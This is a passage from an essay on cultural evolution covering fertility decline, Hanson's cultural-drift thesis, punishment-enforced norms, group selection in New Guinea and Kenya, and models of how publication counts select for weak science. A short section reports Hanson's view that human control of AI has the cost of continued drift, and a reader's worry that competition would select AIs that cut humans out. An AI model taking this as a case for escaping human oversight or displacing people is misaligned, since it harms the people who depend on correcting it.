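Schooling can also change whom people learn from. Colleran describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents pass on a taste for education. More educated groups learn more from teachers and less from parents, so a preference for small families spreads faster. In an extended version with several connected groups, the preference also reaches groups with little schooling.

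The order of events fits this account fairly well. In Europe, the urban upper and professional classes often began having fewer children long before others did. Boyd said that modernisation predicts the transition better than income per head does, and Richerson pointed to the Soviet countries, which never became very rich but made education universal.

The Amish and the Hutterites, Anabaptist communities in North America, are the usual exceptions. They take part in the modern economy and many are well off, yet they still have large families. They have their own ranking of who deserves respect, avoid the mass media and live among relatives. Some Amish work in factories, but only for owners who have agreed to hire no one else. Their case supports the idea that outside influence matters, but it can't show which kind matters, because they keep out both strangers and outside prestige. Boyd answered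 "We don't know" when Walker asked whether prestige was the most important of the cultural forces.

### Rival explanations

Couples may also decide to have fewer children for reasons they can work out themselves. If so, the spread of small families is guided variation, and the threshold of 0.6 no longer applies, because each generation can reach the same conclusion without inheriting it. A fall from five children to two is therefore not by itself evidence of copying.

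One such reason is that fewer children die. Deaths usually fall before births do, and parents who want a certain number of living children then need fewer births. But this can't explain why the number they want has also fallen, to an average of about 1.7 in German-speaking countries. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour serves reproduction in a given environment, argue that parents also invest more in each child as the risk of early death falls. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* contrasts this account with the cultural one.

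Better survival might also help small families to spread by copying. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, modelled F fast and S slow reproducers with birth rates f and s, a common death rate m and room for K people. The fraction of room still free is W = 1 − (F + S)/K, and the two groups change according to

dF/dt = fFW − mF − βFS/K

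dS/dt = sSW − mS + βFS/K

The last term is the net number of people who switch from fast to slow reproduction by copying. Slow reproducers take over if

m < s/(1 + (f − s)/β)

With f = 0.08, s = 0.064 and β = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.025. Fast reproducers win if the death rate is above about 0.031, and both types persist between these two values. When few people die, little room becomes free, so fast reproduction brings little advantage, while copying continues as before. In one simulation, a fall in the death rate halved the average birth rate within two or three generations. The result depends on crowding and on slow reproducers having more social influence, which Wodarz and colleagues assume because such people tend to have more wealth or status. They have shown how survival and copying could together reduce family size, but they haven't tested whether that is what happened.

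The cost of education gives parents another reason to have fewer children, because they can then spend more on each. In one evolutionary version of this idea, the investment eventually leaves the parents with more descendants. The evidence is against that. In a large sample of men in Albuquerque, those with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Colleran cites a 2012 study by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, which found that small family size improved descendants' social position but reduced long-term reproductive success.

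These findings are consistent with the plain economic version, since parents may care about their children's careers and never think about how many grandchildren they will have. Some evidence favours that version. Richerson has read that Hutterite families have shrunk from about seven children to five or six because their colonies can't afford new land and machinery fast enough. This happened even though Hutterite communities shut out the influence of outside prestige. In 2013 Shenk and colleagues compared several kinds of model and found stronger support for the economic ones.

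Women's wages also affect what a child costs, because a woman who can earn more gives up more income when she stays at home with a child. Yet in the late 1980s southern Europe, including Italy, had fewer women in paid work than northern Europe and also fewer births. If paid work were the only influence, southern Europe would have had more births than the north, but births might also fall where women find it hard to combine a job with children.

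Another possibility is that relatives lost influence. Unlike most coworkers, they have an interest in each other's reproduction. In *The Cultural Evolution of Low Fertility*, Newson and colleagues asked women to play an older woman advising a younger one. Those assigned to advise a "daughter" were more inclined to favour whichever choice served reproductive success, whether that meant having a child soon or waiting. If relatives give slightly different advice in real life too, norms could shift as people move to cities and spend less time with them. A role-play about advice is weak evidence about family size, though, and Colleran notes that relatives' actual effects on fertility vary widely.

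These explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour. A couple who imitate their wealthy neighbours' small family may be copying without much thought, or they may be treating the neighbours' choice as evidence of what children cost. Education raises the cost of children and also exposes people to new ideas. According to Colleran, researchers have found strong signs of cultural transmission in populations late in the transition but have had trouble finding them in populations at an early stage. She also reports that studies of who uses contraception within social networks are inconclusive.

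The best sign of copying is that falls in fertility spread to neighbouring groups at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially between groups that share a language, ethnicity or religion. Costs alone would not explain why a shared language matters. Most likely, new careers and rising costs gave some people a reason to have fewer children, and others whose circumstances had changed less copied them. Nobody has measured how much the changed circumstances and the copying each contributed.

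### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Prestige may explain how small families spread. In *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, the economist Robin Hanson prefers Richerson and Boyd's account of the present decline to his own earlier theory, in which elites had fewer children to leave more wealth to each. But he complains that Richerson and Boyd seem uninterested in why the decline has lasted so long without reversing.

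In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson distinguishes practices that a person or firm can change alone from those that a whole culture shares. A firm can try a new tool or accounting method on its own, and practices like these still improve quickly. A norm or a mark of status is much harder to change alone, because other people penalise those who depart from it. Hanson thinks such shared features improve mainly when whole cultures compete and some of them die out.

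In Hanson's account, the world of three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were largely independent and reluctant to change. War, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful norms, and their neighbours replaced them. Nation states have since absorbed the peasant cultures, and a single elite culture now dominates the world, so there is much less variety. Selection is also weaker, because peace, health and wealth keep nearly all cultures alive. Norms change faster from within because people admire activists who campaign to change them. Meanwhile, the economy that norms have to suit now doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson concludes that norms are likely to drift into maladaptation.

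Hanson calls this "cultural drift", a term that covers both random change and change in a consistent direction as people return to inclinations that earlier cultures had suppressed. Hanson suggests that farming societies trained people out of the habits of foragers, and that the shift towards more leisure, travel and promiscuity, less religion and fewer children may be a return to those habits.

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to almost stop. Small, insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), which double about every twenty years, would then dominate. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold in 200 years. Richerson once made a rough projection in which Anabaptists became half of all North Americans in about 200 years. But such groups have to keep both their birth rates and their members. Hutterite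 families have already become somewhat smaller, and Richerson says that the Mormons have mostly gone through the transition to smaller families.

The claim that fewer people means less innovation is also disputed. *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument* questions whether technological progress simply follows the number of people, while someone replying there argues that the best models and data do show innovation falling with population. Boyd told Walker that each additional person adds less benefit than the last, and that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size.

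Stronger selection between cultures might not favour large families, which is a more basic problem for Hanson's conclusion. Walker asked Boyd and Richerson whether the persistence of low fertility meant that such selection had weakened. Boyd agreed that there is now little variation, but asked why selection would favour larger families. A fall in births temporarily raises the proportion of people of working age, which helps a country grow richer, and other countries may then imitate it. If cultures compete mainly through wealth and imitation, stronger selection could spread small families faster. Hanson's conclusion requires cultures to prevail by having more descendants, which takes centuries.

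### Whether fertility is the only clear case

A reader of Hanson's blog objected that low fertility was the only maladaptive trend Hanson had identified. Hanson replied that cultural drift generally causes many maladaptations, so we should expect others. Elsewhere he has named other trends he suspects are maladaptive, including rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, too much regulation of commerce, and excessive spending on education and medicine.

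The reply assumes the theory that the reader was questioning. Someone who doubts that weak selection has damaged modern norms won't accept further damage as a prediction without an independent case. For each suspected practice, Hanson would need to show that it makes a culture or its members less likely to last, and that it spread because selection had weakened. Excessive spending on medicine, for example, may well be wasteful, but waste alone doesn't show either of these things. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson calls the fall in fertility the clearest example.

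Norms can also become maladaptive without drifting, when they stay the same while the world changes. The economist Giuliano, reviewing research on cultural norms, describes growing evidence of norms that were adaptive in the past and became maladaptive in new surroundings. Hanson recognises a related explanation for low fertility, in which old habits go wrong because the cues that guide them no longer indicate what they once did. Copying prestigious people could be such a habit. Hanson argues that weak selection would still matter, because it slows the correction of such errors. This is reasonable, but weak selection would then explain only why low fertility lasts, and something else would have to explain how it began.

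### Competition among AIs

Hanson has suggested that AI could restore the missing selection. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* assumes AI systems that can do whatever people do and, like people, get their norms from a culture. Owners could make such AIs faster than the economy grows, so the AIs' wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it. Groups of AIs with costly norms would then fail, much as poor peasant cultures with such norms once did. Hanson is less sure that cultural variety would return, since cheap communication would push AIs towards a single culture. Hanson also sees no reason why their norms should change more slowly from within.

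In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson adds the condition that people must accept market control over AIs. He thinks they might, although most oppose giving markets more control over human life. The condition would fail if people came to love AIs enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to require that AIs keep to human values. Hanson therefore counts continued cultural drift as a downside of efforts to keep AI under human control.

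One reader objected that Hanson uses "adaptive" to describe three different things: a culture that spreads well, a culture that helps its human members have children, and an AI that earns enough for its owner to run more copies of it. Competition would select for the last of these. Nothing in Hanson's mechanism makes profitable AIs preserve human families, and the reader thought the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The reader also pointed out that modern capitalist cultures have very low birth rates. Hanson says that AIs would solve the population problem if they fully substitute for human beings, so his proposal would rescue economic growth and innovation without necessarily raising human fertility, and it would not help those who worry about low fertility because they want there to be more people.

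### Bad for reproduction and bad for people

A practice is maladaptive for reproduction if people who adopt it leave fewer descendants than they otherwise would. This doesn't mean it is bad for those people. Couples who have two children can give each more schooling and property, and many say they want two. Richerson remarked that most parents call having children the most important thing they ever did, even if they had only a couple.

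Changes that raise the birth rate can also make people worse off. Colleran notes that relatives may hold considerable power over women of childbearing age, and they could harm these women by pressing them to have more children. Hanson acknowledges that bringing back poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but would cause severe suffering. The people who suffered would gain nothing from belonging to a better adapted culture.

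Some people don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs a lineage that lasts. This is true, but people can also pass on their values to other people's children, which is how the small family spread.

That route is limited because a culture with too few births needs a continuing supply of recruits. Richerson and colleagues cite historical evidence that cities with low birth rates and high death rates once survived by drawing in people from the countryside. A modern low-fertility culture could last in the same way, as long as other groups have more children than they need to replace themselves and some of those children leave, though the Amish take great care to keep theirs from leaving.

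## Group norms in New Guinea: punishment and competition between groups

A couple can decide to have two children without waiting for anyone else, but many other norms carry penalties for the first people to break them. Boyd and Richerson modelled such penalties in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. The title includes "or Anything Else" because if people punish those who break a norm, and also those who fail to punish, each person does better by complying even when the norm helps nobody.

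### Why it can pay to follow a useless norm

Suppose a norm burdens the people who follow it and gives them nothing in return. Without enforcement, it declines as people notice that they do better by ignoring it. If everyone punishes norm-breakers, people do better by following the norm whenever the punishment is worse than the burden. But punishing takes time and starts quarrels, so people who follow the norm and leave the punishing to others, whom theorists call second-order free riders, do better than the punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that even if punishers gain something privately, punishment can become only modestly common as long as others can free-ride on it.

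Boyd and Richerson's solution is to treat failure to punish as an offence too. Someone who lets a non-punisher off has also failed to punish, so the same rule applies to them.

A simplified version needs four quantities. Let c be the cost of following the norm, k the cost of punishing one offender, s the harm one punisher does to an offender, and n the number of people in the group. Where everybody else complies and punishes, a lone offender faces n − 1 punishers. Following the norm then pays if

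c < (n − 1)s

and punishing an offender pays if

k < (n − 1)s

Neither condition includes a benefit from the norm. If each act of compliance produces a total benefit b that the whole group shares equally, the person who complies gets back b/n, and the first condition becomes c − b/n < (n − 1)s. In a large group b/n is usually small, so useful and useless norms are almost equally stable. A harmful norm, for which b is negative, can also be stable.

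In a hypothetical village of 51 adults, a taboo forbids eating a fish that is good food. Finding other food takes each adult 10 days of work a year. If someone eats the fish, each of the other 50 withholds one day of help from them and loses half a day in favours by doing so. The fish-eater saves 10 days of work but loses 50 days of help. A neighbour who keeps helping the fish-eater saves half a day but is punished in the same way, and also loses 50. Everybody would gain 10 days a year if the taboo disappeared, but the first person to break it ends up 40 days worse off.

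Eating the fish is worthwhile only when fewer than ten neighbours punish it. A village without the taboo is also stable, because a lone supporter of the taboo could not make anyone give up the fish. By withholding help from 50 fish-eaters, that person would lose 25 days, while each fish-eater would lose only one. This makes enforcement hard to start. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) suggest that people punish offenders together, and only when doing so is worthwhile. In the example, eleven villagers acting together could make fish-eaters lose more than they gain.

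Conformist transmission can also keep an unwanted practice going, but only among people inclined to conform, whereas punishment constrains everyone. Even if all the villagers privately wanted to eat the fish and knew that the others did too, they would still need to agree on a day to start, because anyone who ate it alone could be punished.

Some evidence suggests that people enforce norms whether or not the norms are useful. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can maintain. In an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, people in 16 societies played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and punish one another. Contributions were high in societies where people punished low contributors, but stayed low where they punished generous contributors as well.

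### What selects among stable norms

If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, it can't explain why a society has one norm rather than another. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014) attribute much of the variety to historical accident, which leaves neighbouring groups enforcing different customs. They propose that cultural group selection makes norms that help groups more common than accident alone would.

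When one group destroys, absorbs or scatters another, the defeated group's norms disappear even if most of its members survive. The Comanche, for instance, took captives who became Comanche within one or two generations.

Groups can also grow at different rates without fighting. In the twentieth-century United States, differences in birth rates mattered more than conversions in determining which Protestant churches grew. The Amish population is likewise growing faster than neighbouring populations because the Amish have more children.

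The remaining route, which does not require any group to fail, is for individuals to copy the norms of a more successful group or move to it. In one experiment, people readily left model societies that could not punish free riders and joined ones that could.

In this version of the theory, nobody has to sacrifice anything for the group, because punishment makes it in each person's interest to comply with their group's norms. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes it from an older version in which conformity leads people to accept real losses for the common good. Smith finds the older version implausible. In economic games, people who copy others mostly copy whoever earns the most, and since the highest earners tend to be selfish, copying often reduces cooperation.

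A norm benefits a group in this sense if it helps the group to last, grow or attract imitators, which may not be good for its members. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid other peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men. Warriors who show cowardice can expect men of their own age group to beat and fine them. Richerson and colleagues report that raids between ethnic groups account for half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana themselves accounts for one per cent. The norm against cowardice wins cattle and pasture for the Turkana, but it does great harm to the men who follow it and to their neighbours.

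### How often New Guinea clans disappeared

To estimate how fast the first of these routes works, we need to know how often groups fail. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) draws its evidence from ethnographers' accounts of New Guinea, where small groups had fought one another until recently. One of its best-documented cases is the Mae Enga of the central highlands, whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt began to study in 1955. According to Turchin's *Counterproductive Way of War*, Enga women grew sweet potatoes and raised pigs, while the men's main occupation was war. Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died from warfare.

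Soltis and colleagues calculated from Meggitt's data that 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. According to Turchin's post *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent across the New Guinea peoples they examined, with a median of 16.7. The Mae Enga rate is close to that median, even though a reader of the post warned that the Enga were unusually quarrelsome.

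A clan typically went extinct by losing a war to a neighbour, after which most of its members scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Rarely did everyone die. The old clan's norms disappear if the refugees have to live by their hosts' rules, but refugees who keep their own ways bring those norms into the host clans and make the groups more alike.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that, at these rates, a norm that benefits groups could spread to most of a population of groups in 500 to 1,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that clans with a certain norm never break up, that clans without it break up at the median rate, and that the surviving clans divide to fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows each generation by a factor of

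1/(1 − 0.167) = 1.2

For a norm to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans, the ratio of clans with it to clans without it has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. This takes 24 generations, or about 600 years, if the norm fully protects clans from breaking up, and about 1,150 years if it only halves the risk. At the lowest breakup rate Soltis and colleagues found, even a norm that gave complete protection would need nearly 7,000 years.

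Turchin, who studies the growth of states, thinks that these figures exaggerate how much selection there was. Clans are the smallest units, grouped into tribes, then dialect groups such as the Mae Enga, then the Enga as a whole. Clans failed often, but whole cultures rarely did, as the island's more than 1,000 surviving languages suggest. Mountains and forest kept the fighting local, so clans mostly destroyed other clans that spoke the same language. If those clans also had the same norms, replacing one with another left the norms unchanged. Turchin concludes that cultural group selection in New Guinea was very weak despite the constant war.

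This objection doesn't affect the extinction rates, but it limits what we can conclude from them. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years applies to a norm that some clans have and others lack. Such a norm could spread among neighbouring clans and then stop at the edge of the language group, where extinctions were much rarer.

### Norms that change within decades

At the median rate of clan extinction in New Guinea, a norm that fully protected clans would spread from 50 per cent of clans to 59 per cent in fifty years, or two generations. Views on marriage, work or religion in today's societies can change far more than that within one lifetime. The replacement of failed groups is therefore too slow to have produced most of the recent changes in norms, or to have shown whether the new norms help groups survive. A norm that harms a group's survival could become nearly universal, and then be replaced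 by another, before many groups had failed because of it.

The other two routes can work faster. Large differences in birth rates shift the balance between groups within a century, as they did among American Protestants, if children stay in the group they were born into. Imitation can be faster still, because a government or a movement can try to adopt other people's institutions within a few years of seeing them succeed.

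But imitation is less reliable than replacement. A clan that takes over another's land brings all its norms, including those whose value nobody recognises, while imitators have to choose what to copy. Richerson and colleagues note that outsiders seldom see all of an institution's rules working together, and that an institution is hard to try out because it needs many participants from the start. In a 2016 commentary on their review, Carlos Santana and colleagues used the blending of religions to argue that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that cultural group selection may not explain which ones. A society that copies a richer one can easily pick up habits that had nothing to do with the richer society's wealth, just as individuals do when they copy prestigious people.

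When norms change within decades, then, forces inside groups and people's choices about what to imitate matter most. Neither necessarily favours norms that help a group last, though people may well choose such norms if they can see this effect.

### How much groups differ

Selection between groups can occur only if the groups differ. The usual measure of this difference is F_ST, the proportion of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups instead of within them. Suppose two clans are the same size, and 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other approve of a practice. The variance between the clans is 0.01 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.04. If the figures were 90 and 10 per cent, F_ST would be 0.64.

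Richerson and colleagues derive from the Price equation a condition for a trait that costs individuals something but benefits their group. It can spread if

group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

With an F_ST of 0.04, the benefit has to be more than 24 times the cost. Richerson and colleagues used opinion surveys from many countries and found F_ST values above 0.01 for every kind of group they compared, and above 0.6 for some traits. Between neighbouring countries, cultural F_ST was about ten times as large as genetic F_ST.

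In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) later measured F_ST among herders in northern Kenya who compete for pasture and water. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups about 49 norms. The table gives their results, a genetic figure they cite for comparison, and the benefit each value would require.

| Groups compared | F_ST | Required ratio of benefit to cost |
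|---|---|---|
| Norms, between the four ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |
| Norms, between subdivisions of one ethnic group | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 |
| Genes, between neighbouring ethnic groups in Congo (highest value) | 0.002 | 499 |

The second row supports Turchin's objection, although it covers clans in Kenya rather than New Guinea. If New Guinea clans within a language group were about as similar to each other as the Kenyan ones, selection was weakest at the level where extinction was most common.

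The condition matters less for norms that people enforce. Once punishment makes individuals no worse off for complying than for not complying, any benefit to the group is enough. The groups must still differ in the norm, though, and critics doubt that the surveys show the right kind of difference. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson objected in 2016 that customs often change gradually with distance. Samples from two distant places will then differ even if no boundary separates the groups, and there are no distinct units to select. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) reports fieldwork in two regions with many ethnic groups, which supported neither the prediction that the cultural group is the unit that evolves nor the prediction that selection makes cultures more uniform.

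Handley and Mathew's study partly answers Ross and Atkinson. They also gave people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked what that person should do. People were less likely to favour cooperation if the stranger's group had different norms. A rise in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that they would favour it, while distance had no clear effect of its own. But distance and F_ST were strongly correlated (0.93), which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, and these were the least closely tied to distance. Cooperation may also have come first, since peoples on good terms visit, marry and learn from each other, and may grow more alike as a result.

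Migration also threatens differences between groups. It wears down genetic differences because newcomers keep their genes, but they can adopt local customs. Richerson and colleagues list several things that encourage this, including punishment, conformity and markers such as dialect, which show learners whom to imitate. Smith considers the evidence for widespread conformity weak. Punishment doesn't depend on conformity, since even migrants who copy only what benefits them will follow a norm that their neighbours enforce.

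### Whether self-interest is enough

Smith mainly doubts that selection among groups is needed to explain norms that help the group. People judge the norms around them and try to change those that don't suit them. Because a person's fortunes often depend on the group's, especially in wartime, self-interested people will often design rules that help the group. Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham propose something similar but put more emphasis on coercion, with self-interested people making rules together and imposing them on others. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated populations in which selection among individuals was enough to produce cooperation backed by modest punishment.

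The norms people report, in a survey for example, may also be a poor guide to what they do. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status neighbours. But Mukogodo parents invest more in daughters, who have better marriage prospects than the sons of poor families.

Richerson and colleagues accept that people help relatives, return favours and guard their reputations, but doubt that this explains large-scale cooperation. Most men on a Turkana raid are not close kin, and they come from several territories, so reputation alone can't make all of them cooperate. Handley and Mathew add that people can't benefit from a better norm by adopting it alone. Someone who stops stealing from strangers while everybody else continues only loses. To benefit, that person has to move to a group with the better norm or persuade most of their own group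 to switch together.

But the members of a group sometimes switch norms together on purpose. Richerson and colleagues themselves describe one such switch in medieval Genoa, which happened without a rival destroying the city. Genoese merchants had long relied on personal reputation to keep their trading partners honest. As the merchants grew rich, checking reputations took too much of their time, and they eventually settled on formal courts modelled on Roman law, which the Church had preserved.

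Both explanations can therefore apply to the same norm. Self-interest explains why people comply with a norm once others enforce it, and why they sometimes bargain for a new one. Competition between groups affects which of these bargains last and spread. Separating the two effects would require records of how particular norms began and what happened to groups that chose differently, and such records are scarce. One exception in the Kenyan data suggests that deliberate choice can outweigh cultural similarity. The Rendille, who are few and militarily weak, were more willing to cooperate with the powerful Samburu than with another clan of their own people. Handley and Mathew suspect that Rendille elders had discussed the matter.

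## Research methods selected by publication counts

University research groups come and go within a career, whereas clans in New Guinea replaced one another over centuries. Hiring committees often choose researchers by counting their published papers, which influences whose methods continue. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that this can make research methods steadily worse even if every researcher is honest. The conditions for evolution hold because labs differ in their methods, some methods lead to more publications and so to more jobs, and students learn methods from their supervisors.

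### Low statistical power

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it indicates an effect that doesn't exist, which researchers usually try to keep to 5 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong. It depends on power, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

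Jacob Cohen warned psychologists in 1962 that most of their studies had very low power. To see whether such warnings had worked, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. For small effects, where the averages of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, mean power was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect three times out of four. Power showed no upward trend over that period.

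A rough calculation shows why studies with low statistical power might help a researcher publish more. Suppose a researcher can recruit 800 people, and one in ten of the available hypotheses is true. One study with 400 people in each of two groups has about 80 per cent power to detect a small effect. Its chance of a positive result is 12.5 per cent, with 8 percentage points coming from true hypotheses and 4.5 from false ones. Five studies with 80 people per group have only about 24 per cent power each, but together they yield 0.345 positive results on average, nearly three times as many from the same number of people. The share of positive results that are false rises from 36 to 65 per cent. If journals publish only positive results, running the five weak studies helps the researcher's career but makes the published findings less reliable.

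### A model without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath's model has 100 labs. Each has a power W and an effort e between 1 and 100, which represents all the care a lab takes to avoid false positives. A lab's false-positive rate is

W/(1 + (1 − W)e)

and the probability that it starts a new study in a given time step is

1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

so careful labs work more slowly. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Labs can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

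After each step, one lab closes and another opens. The model draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest, then draws another ten and lets the one with the most credit for publications found the new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give these results for three levels of effort:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per step | True positives per step | False positives per step | All positives per step | False discovery rate |
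|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.078 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.199 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.680 | 88% |

A lab that makes the least effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. Working faster accounts for a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of 5.4 arises because more of its studies give positive results, nearly all of them false. The low-effort lab also makes slightly more true discoveries per step, but readers can't tell them from the false ones.

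All labs began with an effort of 75. At that level, one point less effort raises output by only about 0.6 per cent, a difference no committee would notice in a single candidate. Over a million steps, such differences added up, and effort fell to very low levels. Random changes were as likely to raise effort as to lower it, so the decline belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, unlike the improvement of the wheel in Lille.

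Smaldino and McElreath also ran the model with effort fixed and power free to change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so labs got positive results for every hypothesis they tested, true or false. Smaldino and McElreath consider this unrealistic because institutions can check some aspects of power, whereas reviewers find false positives very hard to spot.

The survey of power supports the model less directly than it may seem to. In the model, power describes a lab's whole way of reaching conclusions, including any choices it makes after seeing the data, so power can be high even when samples are small. The 44 reviews measured only the formal power of statistical tests, and they showed that it stayed low, not that it fell. This is consistent with selection having already lowered power, but also with researchers simply continuing to do what their teachers did.

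### A count as a proxy for quality

Donald Campbell, an early Darwinian theorist of social change, also stated what is now called Campbell's law. It holds that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt the number and distort whatever it should measure. The usual examples involve deliberate gaming. One team showed how easily researchers could inflate their h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The team posted six fake papers that heavily cited its own work, and its members' Google Scholar scores rose sharply.

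Selection can produce the distortions that Campbell's law describes even when nobody games the measure. If the labs with the most papers train the next generation of researchers, any habit that produces papers will spread, including habits that people adopted in good faith. Selecting by profit or user ratings can cause the same problem.

Universities have reasons for counting papers anyway. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by four of that management journal's editors, points out that even expert readers struggle to judge work outside their specialty. Promotion cases also pass from departments to provosts and boards, and the people at each stage know less about the field. They can all compare counts. The editors think counts were a workable proxy as long as a paper in a top journal took years of work.

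Hiring standards have risen. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by France's national research centre had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But longer lists could come from more co-authorship rather than hastier work. Ten researchers who each write one paper alone can list one each, but if each of those papers had three authors from the group, everyone could list three.

Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, checked how much of the growth this explains, using records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions. The main analysis compared the first ten years of researchers who began publishing in 1996–1999 with those of researchers who began in 2011–2014. In five fields of science, engineering and health, papers per researcher rose by 22 to 46 per cent, but authors per paper rose by 39 to 62 per cent. When Leibel divided the credit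 for each paper among its authors, output per researcher changed by between −9 and +8 per cent, and the small rise, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared under other reasonable assumptions.

This fits poorly with the model, in which output should rise as effort falls. The data leave out psychology and most of the social sciences, where the evidence on statistical power comes from, and a typical paper may now contain more work than it used to. Still, selection on publication counts may have favoured collaboration more than carelessness in the fields the data cover. Smaldino and McElreath themselves mention that contributing a little to many projects yields more publications than contributing a lot to a few.

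### Replication

The usual remedy for false findings is replication. Smaldino and McElreath made conditions in the model extremely favourable to it. Labs could always publish replications, for half the credit of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from that finding. When they fixed replications at 25 or even 50 per cent of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

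Punishing carelessness fails here because only the best performers found new labs. Suppose half of all labs are careless, and four in five of those get caught and ruined. One lab in ten is then careless but escapes being caught. A random sample of ten labs has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one such lab. If these labs outscore every careful one, and the best performer in each sample founds the next lab, careless labs found 65 per cent of new labs, even though they make up only half of the population and do terribly on average.

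*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team later rebuilt the model from its written description, at first without the original modellers' involvement. Most results matched closely. One did not, because in the runs where labs could change how often they replicated, the original program had ignored each lab's own rate and always used the starting rate of 1 per cent.

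In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 steps and then declines. A replication earns 0.5 for certain, while a careful lab's new study earns 1 with a probability of 0.125, so replicating earns more on average at first. But labs that only replicate gain nothing from care, which slows them down. Once effort falls below about 3.6, more than half of new studies come out positive, so they earn more on average than replications, leaving aside bonuses and penalties. The false-positive rate still ends at about 67 per cent. In a published correction, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) accepted the error and maintained their conclusions.

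The conclusion still held, but part of the explanation changed. Effort falls at first because replication rises, not in spite of it. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the mistake.

### Negative results, peer review and lotteries

Changing how universities hire could take decades, but journals and funders can change their rules quickly. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, tested whether these faster changes would be enough if universities kept rewarding publication counts. In their version of the model, each study costs one unit of money, and labs must win grants to continue.

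In the 2019 model, publishing negative results helped only when journals published them almost as often as positive ones, or when they earned almost as much prestige. If journals accept every positive result and 90 per cent of negative ones, a lab with a 5 per cent false-positive rate publishes about 91 papers from 100 studies, and one with a 67 per cent rate publishes about 97. That small advantage is enough for the higher rate to spread if the most productive labs train the next generation. The model leaves out the time that careful work takes. If the least careful labs run 1.6 times as many studies, as in the 2016 model, they publish more even when journals accept every result.

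Better peer review did little on its own unless it was nearly perfect. Very good reviewing kept errors out of the published literature, but the labs went on producing them.

How funders chose among labs mattered more. Giving grants to the labs with the most papers made things worse, and a pure lottery was no better in the long run, because random awards don't counteract the selection for publishing more. Giving every grant to the most rigorous applicant worked well when grants were small. So did a modified lottery, which draws at random among labs that meet a minimum standard. Excluding only labs with false-positive rates of at least 30 per cent often cut the false discovery rate by 60 per cent, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record. Very large grants weakened the effect, since a lucky early winner could publish for a long time without qualifying again.

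All of this assumes that a funder can observe a lab's false-positive rate. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is notoriously difficult to judge, and any formula for judging it could become another target. A low threshold at least makes judging easier, because the judges need to recognise only the worst work.

### Habit or knowing choice

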